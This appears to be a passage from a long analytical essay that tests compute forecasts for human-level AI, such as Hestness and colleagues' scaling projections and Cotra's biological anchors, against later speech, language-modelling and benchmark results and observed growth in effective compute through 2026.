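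Comparing the projection with real systems requires assuming a number of passes through the training data. Whisper made about eight, which would bring the projected total to 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is a little over one order of magnitude too high if IBM's 2017 system counts as the milestone, and too low by almost as much if Whisper does. Whisper's 680,000 hours of audio are reasonably close to the projected 480,000, and it has about twice the projected number of parameters, but it also had to learn dozens of other languages and how to translate them. A proper test would need a later recogniser's character error rate on the recordings that Hestness and colleagues used, and nobody seems to have published that figure.

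## Language modelling and reading tests

Hestness and colleagues made their largest forecasts for language. In 2019 they projected that a network would need 146 billion parameters and 3.4 trillion characters of training text to predict English at 0.70 bits per character. The next year OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, which provided a point of comparison for the forecast.

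A language model reads some text and gives a probability to each possible next character, word or token. If it gave probability p to the character that came next, its loss on that character is −log₂(p) bits. The loss is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and four bits for a probability of 1/16. The average loss over a long text is the score in bits per character, and lower is better. Some researchers use natural logarithms and report nats instead. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

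### How well people predict text

Claude Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), described a guessing game that measures the same skill in people. A player sees the start of a passage and guesses the next letter until they get it right. After seeing 100 letters, the player guessed the next one correctly on the first try 80 times out of 100. An identical twin who would make the same guesses could rebuild the passage from the number of guesses each letter took. Those numbers therefore set bounds on the entropy of English, which is the number of bits per letter that a perfect predictor would need. Shannon estimated it at between 0.6 and 1.3.

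The upper figure, 1.3, is the closest to a human score, because a code built from the player's guesses would need that many bits. The lower figure is a limit on perfect prediction, and no player reached it.

According to *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019), Shannon's only player was his wife. Ren and colleagues repeated the game online with 683 people and got an upper figure of 1.22. That figure involves some extrapolation to unlimited context; the lowest value they measured directly was 1.41. They also describe an earlier experiment in which 12 players bet on the next letter instead of guessing it, and scored between 1.29 and 1.90.

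Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Entropy of Ukrainian*, tested people and models on the same sentences from Ukrainian news published after the models' training data ended. The upper estimate for people was 1.20 bits per character, while Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.98 with one billion parameters and 0.72 with 27 billion. The human estimate leaves out the worst 65% of sessions, on the grounds that many volunteers weren't trying. It rises to 1.83 if all but a few suspicious sessions are included, and falls to 0.90 if only the best fifth are.

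The guessing game can't show whether people or language models predict better. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that players try to name the right letter, while a language model estimates the probability of each letter. Guess counts therefore give only a range for the entropy. In the Ukrainian experiment that range was 0.60 to 1.20, which includes Gemma's 0.72.

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, ran a cleaner test. Sixty people read random web text and made 18,530 guesses at the next token. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Even GPT-Neo-125M, about a thousandth of GPT-3's size, beat every participant. Practice didn't seem to help much, as the seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%.

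Tokens are often fragments of words, which are awkward for people to predict. The gap shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words. They also cite an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues in which 50 people predicted the words of a podcast. The participants' combined guesses were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2.

In a second experiment, Shlegeris and colleagues asked 54 people to estimate probabilities. People can't assign a probability to each of 50,000 tokens, so participants saw two candidate tokens and gave odds on which was real. Their estimated loss was higher than that of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 117 million parameters. Part of this gap is probably because people are bad at giving calibrated odds, and the participants could choose from only 11 settings.

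GPT-Neo-125M was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP of compute. If the milestone is predicting the next token as well as people do, machines reached it with that much compute or less.

### Testing the two language forecasts

Hestness and colleagues chose a target of 0.70 bits per character because it is close to the estimated lower limits on the entropy of English. Their starting recurrent network, at 1.30 bits per character, had already equalled Shannon's human figure, though on different text. A target of 1.22, the figure from Ren and colleagues, would have required only (1.30 ÷ 1.22)^(1/0.092) ≈ 2 times as much data and about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per pass, so choosing 0.70 instead raised the forecast by five orders of magnitude.

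They made a second forecast for a network that predicts whole words:

| | Characters | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Starting loss | 1.30 bits per character | 3.37 nats per word |
| Target | 0.70 bits per character | 2.48 nats per word |
| Learning curve | 9.39 × m^(−0.092) | 13.0 × m^(−0.066) |
| Training text | 3.4 trillion characters | 77 billion words |
| Parameters | 146 billion | 23.8 billion |
| FLOP per training step | 1.26 × 10¹⁶ | 1.44 × 10¹⁵ |
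| Seconds per step, one chip | 1,007 | 115 |
| Days per pass, one chip | 3.5 million | 31,000 |
| FLOP per pass | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²² |

The last row is calculated from the three above it by working out the number of steps in a pass and multiplying by the FLOP per step.

The two targets are the same. The word data averages about 5.1 characters per word, so 2.48 nats (3.58 bits) per word is 0.70 bits per character. The word network starts much closer to this target, at the equivalent of 0.96 bits per character, so the forecasts differ by a factor of about 100 for nominally the same level of prediction. One likely reason it starts closer is that the experiments behind the curve limited the vocabulary to the 10,000 most common words (Hestness et al., 2017).

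Developers usually report loss per token, and different models divide text into tokens differently. *The Pile* (2021), which describes a large collection of text for training and testing models, converts the loss to bits per byte:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × loss in nats ÷ ln 2

Bits per byte is almost the same as bits per character, because an ordinary English letter takes one byte. GPT-3 scored 0.62 on OpenWebText2, a set of web pages linked to on Reddit, and 0.71 on Pile-CC, a broader sample of the web. Gopher, the DeepMind model described in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), scored 0.69 on Pile-CC. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports that Chinchilla scored 0.67 on Pile-CC.

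*LLMZip* (Valmeekam, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) tested Meta's LLaMA-7B, which took about 4 × 10²² FLOP to train. The model scored 0.71 on Wikipedia text, which it had probably seen in training, but 0.85 on a newly released book.

| Text | Model | Bits per character | Training FLOP | Error, character forecast | Error, word forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText2 | GPT-3 | 0.62 | 3.1 × 10²³ | +1.1 | −1.0 |
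| Pile-CC | Gopher | 0.69 | 5.8 × 10²³ | +0.8 | −1.2 |
| Wikipedia | LLaMA-7B | 0.71 | 4 × 10²² | +2.0 | −0.1 |
| New book | LLaMA-7B | 0.85 | 4 × 10²² | Not reached | Not reached |

On web pages, the character forecast was about ten times too high and the word forecast about ten times too low. The word result is weaker evidence, because a smaller model might also have reached the target. On the Wikipedia text, LLaMA-7B came within a hundredth of a bit of the target, using almost exactly the compute in the word forecast.

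The character forecast got the size of the model nearly right. It overestimated compute mostly because it assumed that the network would train on more text and process one character at a time. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens of three or four characters each, which is perhaps a third as much text as the forecast called for, and it processed several characters at every step.

None of these texts quite matches the one in the forecast. Hestness and colleagues used the Billion Word dataset, a shuffled collection of single sentences, so their networks had at most about a sentence of context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that models' loss on web text keeps falling as context grows to about 10,000 characters, and that poems are much harder to predict than Wikipedia. A score of 0.70 is therefore easier to reach on whole web pages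 than on isolated sentences.

The Ukrainian test is closer to the original conditions because its sentences have at most 200 characters. The largest Gemma 3, trained with about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, fell just short of 0.70 on it. That makes 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP look about right, but Gemma benefited from six years of improvements in methods and was trained mostly on other languages.

The word forecast can also be compared with scores per word. A loss of 2.48 nats is a perplexity of e^2.48, or about 12. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. GPT-3 had a perplexity of 20.5 on Penn Treebank, an old collection of newspaper text, so by that test ten times the forecast compute wasn't enough to reach the target. A 2020 presentation gave 12 as the human perplexity, which would make the target human level after all. Shlegeris and colleagues rejected that number after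 tracing it to a curve that related models' perplexity to people's ratings of their sentences and was extended far beyond the models it was fitted to.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

Hestness and colleagues fitted their curves to recurrent networks, but every model in the comparison is a transformer. In 2017 they had found almost the same exponent, 0.066, for two quite different recurrent designs. If transformers had that exponent too, switching to them would reduce the data needed by a constant factor.

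The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues described earlier suggest that the saving grows with scale instead. Multiplying GPT-3's compute by their three estimates of it, the largest of which is an extrapolation, gives a rough idea of what a recurrent network would have needed for the same score:

| Transformer's advantage | Recurrent network's compute, FLOP | Error, character forecast |
|---|---|---|
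| No correction | 3.1 × 10²³ | +1.1 |
| 7.9 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | +0.2 |
| 29 | 9 × 10²⁴ | −0.4 |
| 352 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | −1.5 |

The first row applies to a forecast of what 2019 methods could do, since transformers were already two years old. One of the corrected rows is better for testing whether the curve for recurrent models continued as predicted, and on that test the forecast may well have been too low.

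Hestness and colleagues were more pessimistic about hardware. One pass through the data would have taken about 9,600 years on a single chip, and they thought language modelling would require significant innovation in splitting the work between chips. Within about a year of their forecast, OpenAI had trained GPT-3 with a tenth of that much compute.

### Reading and knowledge tests

Few people care how well a machine guesses the next character, so most claims about human-level language rest on tests with questions and answers.

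| Test | Human score | Early system to pass | Date | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, exact answers | 82.3% | Alibaba and Microsoft systems | January 2018 | Unpublished |
| SQuAD, partial credit | 91.2% | BERT | October 2018 | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| GLUE | 87.1 | XLNet | June 2019 | 4 × 10²¹ |
| SuperGLUE | 89.8 | DeBERTa | January 2021 | About 10²² |
| MMLU | 89.8% | Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | About 5 × 10²⁵ |

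The compute figures are rough. Those for XLNet and DeBERTa come from counting operations, and Google never published one for Gemini Ultra.

SQuAD consists of questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, and every answer is a phrase in the paragraph. A program can therefore do well by finding a phrase of the right kind near words that match the question. In 2017 Jia and Liang added a misleading sentence to each paragraph, and the average score of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%. In response, a 2018 version of SQuAD added more than 50,000 questions that the paragraph doesn't answer. Machines passed the human score on that version in about nine months.

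GLUE combines nine tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its human score came from crowdworkers who had seen about 20 examples of each task, while the models had trained on thousands. Models had also learned shortcuts. BERT, for example, tended to conclude that one sentence followed from another whenever they shared the same words, so it could accept that "the doctor was paid by the actor" implies "the doctor paid the actor".

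SuperGLUE kept the hardest of these tasks and added new ones. When it came out in 2019, the best baseline scored nearly 20 points below people. Google's T5 model closed almost all of that gap within six months.

MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Its makers estimated expert accuracy at 89.8%, based partly on how the top 5% of candidates did in real exams, without having anyone take the whole test. Ordinary crowdworkers scored 34.5%, which GPT-3 beat in 2020 with 43.9%. Hoffmann and colleagues report 67.5% for Chinchilla. Matching the crowdworkers therefore took at most 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and matching the expert estimate took about 5 × 10²⁵. A later review estimated that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so small differences above 90% mean very little.

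### Language models and the language areas of the brain

Cannell compared GPT-3 and Chinchilla with the parts of the cortex that process language, rather than using the benchmarks. He took these language areas to be about 10% of the brain. His figure for a whole human brain up to the age of about 30 is 10²⁵ FLOP, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP for the language areas, compared with 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 6 × 10²³ for Chinchilla.

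Cannell thought the match in ability was close too. The models had mastered syntax and much of the meaning of language. The abilities they lacked, such as long-term memory and general reasoning, depend on other parts of the brain.

The totals agree, but the number of tokens and the computation per token differ greatly. Cannell estimates that a person takes in the equivalent of about 6 × 10⁹ tokens by age 30. GPT-3 was trained on 50 times as many, and Chinchilla on over 200 times as many. The brain's language areas therefore use over 100 times as much computation per token as GPT-3 did in training.

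Cotra's anchors give the same forecasts for the language areas as for the whole visual cortex, since both calculations assume a tenth of the brain:

| Anchor | Forecast, FLOP | Error against GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, unadjusted | 10²³ | −0.5 |
| Lifetime, adjusted | 10²⁶ | +2.5 |
| Neural network | 10²⁹ | +5.5 |

Cannell's claim that the main anchors are orders of magnitude too high also holds for language, if GPT-3 counts as a match for the language areas. If only GPT-4 matched them, at perhaps 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, each error would fall by 1.8 orders of magnitude, but the neural-network anchor would still be nearly four orders of magnitude too high.

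Cannell's evidence for the match comes from brain recordings. In a typical study, people listen to or read sentences while researchers record their brain activity. The researchers then fit a formula that predicts the activity from a language model's internal numbers, and test it on sentences they held back. Cannell concluded from such studies that the brain's language areas seem to learn by predicting words, that they process language in stages ordered similarly to the models' stages, and that on some tests the strongest models predict all of the explainable activity.

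The last of these is less impressive than it sounds, because the explainable part of a brain scan is often small, as it was in the recordings from the visual cortex. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues also challenged the method in 2024 by reanalysing the datasets behind the best-known result. Brain activity changes slowly, and earlier studies had often put neighbouring moments from the same passage in both the fitting and the test data. With the data split that way, a trivial feature that recorded only which moments were close together predicted the activity better than the language models did.

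Even a perfect score would not settle the compute comparison, because two systems can represent a sentence in similar ways and still need very different amounts of computation to learn to do so. I would put more weight on what the models can do with language than on the scans.

### Epoch AI's direct approach

In 2023 Epoch AI proposed a way to forecast human-level work from language models' learning curves. It starts from the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to over 400 training runs:

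loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the entropy of the text, and no model's expected loss can go below it. The other two terms measure how far the model's predictions are from the real distribution of human text, and they shrink as the model and its training data grow.

Epoch AI proposed converting that gap into a length of text. If readers can't tell a model's research papers from a scientist's, the model can presumably do the work of writing them. The compute needed for such close imitation is then an upper bound on what the job requires, because a model might do it without imitating people so closely.

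Here is an illustration with round numbers, not Epoch AI's own estimate:

1. With the published constants, the gap is about 0.31 nats per token for GPT-3 and 0.25 for Chinchilla.
2. A perfect judge gains that much evidence from each token on average. Being 90% sure takes ln 9, or 2.2 nats, so the judge needs about 7 tokens to recognise GPT-3.
3. People are much slower. In OpenAI's tests, readers trying to spot GPT-3's news articles of about 500 words were right 52% of the time, hardly better than chance. That is about 650 tokens, so they were at least 90 times slower than a perfect judge. Call it 100.
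4. To fool such readers for 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a research paper, the gap has to fall to 100 × 2.2 ÷ 10,000 = 0.022.
5. The gap shrinks as compute to the power of 0.154. Going from 0.25 to 0.022 therefore takes about 7 million times Chinchilla's compute, or 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

The weakest assumption is how much slower the readers are than a perfect judge. If they were 1,000 times slower, the bound would fall by six and a half orders of magnitude, to about 10²⁴ FLOP. With a perfect judge, it would be above 10⁴³. The bound also depends on the fitted constants. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted the same training runs in 2024 and got a steeper curve, which lowers the bound in this example from 4 × 10³⁰ to about 4 × 10²⁸.

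Developers have since supplemented imitation with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which rewards a correct program even if a person wouldn't have written it that way. With the original constants, even a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would produce a model that fools the readers in this example for only about 2,800 tokens, yet current models write working programs many times that long. The method still provides an upper bound, but the bound was probably too loose to be much help in predicting when models would become useful.

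## The biological anchors forecast after six years

The tests so far cover how much compute a task needed. Cotra also forecast how fast compute would grow, and that part of biological anchors can now be tested against six years of records. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that Cotra's model gave a probability of about 8% that the compute for transformative AI would be available by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

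### Growth in effective compute

The model's forecast dates depend on effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a company uses twice as much compute as last year and its algorithms are three times as efficient, effective compute has grown sixfold.

In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model that accounts for AI speeding up AI research. This moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Two years later John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with data from Epoch AI. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, uses Crox's comparison to score Cotra's forecast as well. It finds that effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected a factor of 3.6.

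The observed figure combines growth of 3.6 times in physical compute with growth of 3.0 times in algorithmic efficiency. The forecast's combined figure was also 3.6 times, by coincidence. It assumed 1.3 times for algorithms, which leaves about 2.8 times for physical compute. On a log scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap between the forecast and observed figures. Part of the rest comes from training runs getting longer, which both forecasters left out.

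Because growth compounds, effective compute increases by a factor of about 2,200 over six years if it grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, and by a factor of 1.5 million if it grows by a factor of 10.7 a year.

The observed growth rate of effective compute is uncertain, mostly because estimates of algorithmic progress differ. Effective compute grew about 7.6 times a year if algorithmic efficiency improved 2.1 times a year, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments imply for the largest language models. It grew about 6 times a year if the improvement was 1.7 times, as Hernandez and Brown measured on images. It grew 36 times a year if the improvement was tenfold, which Epoch AI more recently said may be the case. Cotra's forecast was too slow on any of these estimates.

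### Spending and prices up to 2025

Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to double about every six months until it reached $1 billion in 2025, and then only every two years, a sharp slowdown that a single growth rate hides. The table gives yearly multiples, with observed figures for spending and price that Crox took from Epoch AI.

| | Cotra, 2020 to 2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Observed |
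|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 4 | 1.41 | 2.5 |
| Compute per dollar | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Algorithms | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Product | 6.9 | 2.4 | 10 to 12 |

Physical compute grew almost as Cotra expected in the first five years. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ by 2025, so a $1 billion run would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Public estimates for the largest runs of 2025 are more than 10²⁶ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4. The forecast was within a factor of about four, and perhaps much closer.

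The forecast came that close because two errors cancelled out. Cotra overestimated spending, expecting a training run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and $80 million by the end of 2021. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and even GPT-4.5 probably cost less than half of the $1 billion forecast for 2025.

But Cotra also underestimated how much compute a dollar would buy. In 2022 Cotra raised the 2025 estimate to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, almost ten times the original, for three reasons that Hadshar quotes:

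- The 2020 report used an ageing Nvidia chip, and its replacement did two to three times as much computation per dollar.
- Large companies paid two to three times less than the rental price Cotra had used.
- Utilisation had risen from about a third of peak speed to about half.

Together these come to a factor of 6 to 14. A score based only on growth rates misses this error, because the forecast had nearly the right rate of improvement but the wrong starting price.

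### How AlexNet slowed the forecast

Cotra wrote that algorithmic progress had received less time than any other major part of the model. The main source was Hernandez and Brown's estimate that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy had halved every 16 months. Cotra also cited commercial programs for solving optimisation problems, whose running time on fixed hardware had halved every 13 months for two decades. A 2013 survey of six other fields suggested a halving every 13 to 36 months, but Cotra relied on a colleague's summary of it.

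Cotra then lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. She reasoned that image classification is a narrow task with a clear score, so many teams can work directly on improving it. Nobody can do that for transformative AI, because no such system exists to measure. Such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

On a log scale, this adjustment accounts for about a third of the gap between 1.3 and 3.0. The other two-thirds was already present in the 1.7 figure from AlexNet.

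AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by 2019, seven years after a network first reached it. Alexander argues that researchers had already found most of the easy savings at that level, while the most advanced models could still improve a lot. Erdil and Besiroglu's results at different accuracy thresholds support the direction of this argument, but their fastest rate was not credible, so a harder target would not necessarily have given Cotra the right number.

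The same paper's figure for machine translation, a gain of almost fourfold a year over three years, was a better clue because translation is closer than image classification to what large language models do. Basing an eighty-year forecast on one task over three years would have been risky, but the AlexNet figure also came from one task.

Cotra also limited the total gain from algorithms, allowing the compute requirement for the short-horizon anchor to fall by only about two orders of magnitude after 2020. That fall would take twenty years if the requirement halved every three years, but about four at the measured rate of a threefold gain every year. If the measured rate applies to transformative AI, algorithmic progress had reached the limit by 2024.

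That is still very uncertain, because the threefold rate comes from measuring how well language models predict text. Cotra may still have been right that progress is slower on transformative AI than on a benchmark.

### The tournament's forecasts

Another group of forecasters used the same AlexNet study. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier questions) and 89 experts on existential risk and related fields. In one question, the institute asked them to predict how much more efficient training on ImageNet would be by the end of 2024 and by the end of 2030, compared with AlexNet.

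Hadshar inferred from the superforecasters' answers that the compute needed would halve every 1.6 years. This was faster than Cotra had assumed, although the superforecasters were more cautious than Cotra about the other inputs. The two rates are not quite comparable, because Cotra had deliberately slowed the rate for a more general task.

One team extrapolated the trend. A 44-fold gain in seven years is equivalent to 8.7-fold in four years and 222-fold in ten. The team multiplied these by the original 44-fold gain to get total gains of 382-fold by 2024 and 9,768-fold by 2030. It started the extrapolation in 2020, although the last measurement was from May 2019. Starting from May 2019 gives about 900-fold by the end of 2024.

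Forecasters who expected slower progress pointed out that nobody had added results to OpenAI's public efficiency list. They also thought researchers cared more about accuracy than efficiency, and that even the best algorithm might need a minimum amount of compute to learn to classify images.

Converted into yearly gains, with 90% ranges for the tournament from Hadshar's second analysis, the estimates are:

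| Estimate | Yearly gain |
|---|---|
| Cotra, for transformative AI | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Superforecasters, ImageNet | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Experts, ImageNet | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Measured at AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, ImageNet | 2.5 |
| Rate used to score Cotra | 3.0 |

Erdil and Besiroglu published their estimate about six weeks after the tournament closed. Their interval, 1.4 to 8, overlaps with the forecasts, so the forecasters could still be right about ImageNet. But the estimate suggests that the AlexNet trend was a poor starting point even for other accuracy levels on the same photographs.

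The superforecasters did much worse on spending. Their median for the largest training run of 2024 was $35 million, and they expected spending to double only every 8.4 years after that. By Epoch AI's estimate, the largest run had already cost $60 million in 2023. When Hadshar put the tournament's median inputs into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. The superforecasters' better forecast for algorithms was far from enough to offset the slow growth they expected in spending.

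Their forecasts of AI capabilities were also too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's forecasts with what happened on MMLU, two other benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a 9.7% probability, and experts in the field had given them 24.6%. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year.

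Both groups were cautious about some technologies but too optimistic about cheap hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than a program that extended the current trend.

Forecasters have kept underestimating AI since then. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, followed by AI experts. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved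 a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

Todd's explanation for the early errors resembles what happened to Cotra. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued.

### Was the requirement too high, or growth too slow?

Alexander thinks Cotra's date was too late almost entirely because of the growth rates. He notes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox updates it with Epoch AI's numbers.

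But Crox also lowered the compute requirement, from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP with 2022 algorithms. The new growth rates alone moved Davidson's date for full automation from about 2040 to late 2034, and the lower requirement alone would have moved it to 2032. The two changes together gave late 2028. The headline date of 2030 is an average over several scenarios.

Crox's lower requirement rests on a guess that the models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research work. Crox put those models at about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute and assumed, as Davidson had, that going from 1% automation to 100% takes a millionfold increase. Someone who thinks the models could do much less, or that the last tasks are much harder, would get a higher requirement from the same method. The 2030 date therefore depends on these assumptions as well as on the corrected growth rates.

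A rough calculation separates the two effects. The table shows the year in which effective compute would reach the median of each anchor if it grew at a constant rate from GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020.

| Anchor | Median FLOP | At 3.6 times a year | At 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2028 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 2033 | 2027 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 2038 | 2030 |
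| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2046 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2051 | 2037 |

The later dates are probably too early, because spending can't keep growing this fast once it becomes a noticeable share of the economy. Cotra's forecast assumed slower spending growth after 2025 for that reason, which is why its median was around 2050.

Faster growth also means that an error in the compute requirement shifts the forecast date less. Cotra's neural-network anchor, scaled down to image classification, gives a forecast 3.4 orders of magnitude above the compute CLIP used. If the requirement for transformative AI were too high by the same amount, the date would be six years too late at the forecast growth rate but only about three years too late at the observed rate.

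### Anchors of 10³⁰ FLOP and above

AI companies rarely publish their training compute, so the largest runs of late 2026 have to be estimated. Growth of 3.6 times a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025 gives about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Chip supplies make a much higher figure unlikely. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped Google-designed AI chips equivalent to 2 million Nvidia H100s. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If all of those chips trained one model at 40% utilisation, they would perform 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days and take 40 years to reach 10³⁰ FLOP.

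Nobody has therefore tried a training run of 10³⁰ physical FLOP. But Cotra's anchors assume the algorithms of 2020, so the fair comparison multiplies the compute of 2026 by six years of algorithmic progress:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Gain over six years | Effective compute in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 24 | 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 2.1 | 86 | 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 3.0 | 730 | 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |

By all three estimates, the largest runs have passed the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ FLOP. None has reached the short-horizon anchor's 10³¹, and the long-horizon and evolution anchors are still many orders of magnitude away.

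According to Todd, models trained at this scale could by April 2026 complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person three hours, and by October they had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. But transformative AI in Cotra's sense has not arrived. Todd notes that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far.

The lifetime anchor now looks somewhat too low, although companies might still find a way to build transformative AI with the compute they have. The record provides very little evidence about the anchors above 10³⁰, because nobody has used enough effective compute to test them.

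Even the early arrival of transformative AI would not necessarily prove that those anchors were too high. Suppose a company builds it in 2028 with 10²⁸ FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency had tripled every year since 2020, that would be equivalent to 7 × 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is above the short-horizon median. With gains of 1.7 times a year, the equivalent would be only 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and the anchor would have been too high by about an order of magnitude.

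Alexander thinks the evidence already rules out an anchor based on a horizon of seconds, because models can do most tasks that take people seconds and are not yet transformative. This confuses the length of a task that a model can finish with Cotra's horizon, H, which is how long training takes to give feedback on one attempt. A language model gets feedback on every token it predicts, and much of what it learns that way carries over to tasks that take hours. That is evidence that H can be short even for fairly long tasks.

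### The argument over the method

Alexander's review defends the report in part. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more compute and has been smooth enough to measure, as Cotra assumed. The extreme anchors look strange but roughly cancel out. Alexander finds that keeping only the anchor based on a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast.

Under Cotra's weights, the median of her full distribution falls within the medium-horizon anchor. It stays there if we remove the lifetime anchor, the evolution anchor and the 10% chance that even evolution's total compute is too low.

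According to a rebuttal on LessWrong, averaging helps only if each estimate comes from sound reasoning. Nearly all the computation in the evolution anchor comes from creatures like nematode worms, and it is hard to see why their nervous systems should be relevant to how much compute an AI needs. The rebuttal compares Cotra to an economist whose growth forecast allows for both the return of Christ and a gift of alien technology. Even if the effects of the two cancelled out, a government would still doubt the rest of the forecast.

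This is a reasonable criticism of the evolution anchor, but it doesn't explain why the date was wrong. Without that anchor, the forecast would still have used a slow rate of algorithmic progress.

The two sides also disagree about the reasoning models that appeared in 2024, which improve their answers by using more compute when they run. Alexander considers this a small departure from the trend. The rebuttal treats it as the kind of new method Yudkowsky had predicted, pointing out that GPT-5 took less than ten times GPT-4's training compute, while each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times more than the one before. A commenter answered that running a model for longer soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace bigger training runs for long. Cotra's model counts only training compute, so it could include such a gain only as algorithmic progress.

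Cotra's own median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to 2040 as early as August 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Kokotajlo, who had praised the framework, recalls adjusting each number in Cotra's spreadsheet around that time and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the method could produce 2030 as easily as 2050, its users didn't admit that they started from an intuition and looked for numbers to fit. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions.

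The more useful criticism is about the stated uncertainty. Alexander credits Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, with noticing that Cotra used single values for algorithmic progress and the price of compute when both should have been distributions. Cotra spread the compute requirement over more than ten orders of magnitude but gave each anchor only one path for algorithmic progress. Hernandez and Brown's paper alone would have justified a range from Cotra's cautious 1.2-fold gain a year to the fourfold yearly gain in translation. Over six years, the gains from those two rates differ by three orders of magnitude, so a model that included both would have given much more than an 8% chance of having enough compute by 2030.

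## How the choice of threshold changes the verdict

Testing a forecast against milestones in vision, speech or language requires deciding what score or ability counts as human level. Every task covered so far has several defensible answers. The table lists an easier and a harder threshold for each kind of choice.

| Choice | Easier threshold | Harder threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose score | Crowdworkers on MMLU, matched with at most 3 × 10²³ FLOP | Estimated experts on MMLU, matched with about 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 orders of magnitude |
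| One person's score or the best of several | One ImageNet annotator (5.1% error), beaten in 2015 | The better of two annotators on each picture (2.4%), beaten in 2017 | Two years |
| The benchmark's own pictures or new ones | ImageNet, where FixRes roughly matched the middle labeller | ImageNetV2, where it fell below all five | The same network passes and fails |
| One task or a whole faculty | Classifying pictures, forecast at 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Everything the visual cortex does, forecast at 10²⁹ | 3.6 orders of magnitude |
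| First success or reliable use | Whisper's average error in noise, well below people's | No recordings on which it keeps repeating a phrase | The same model passes and fails |

Choosing between a task and a whole faculty changes both the forecast and the observed compute, so the tester has to make the same choice for each.

### How people take the test

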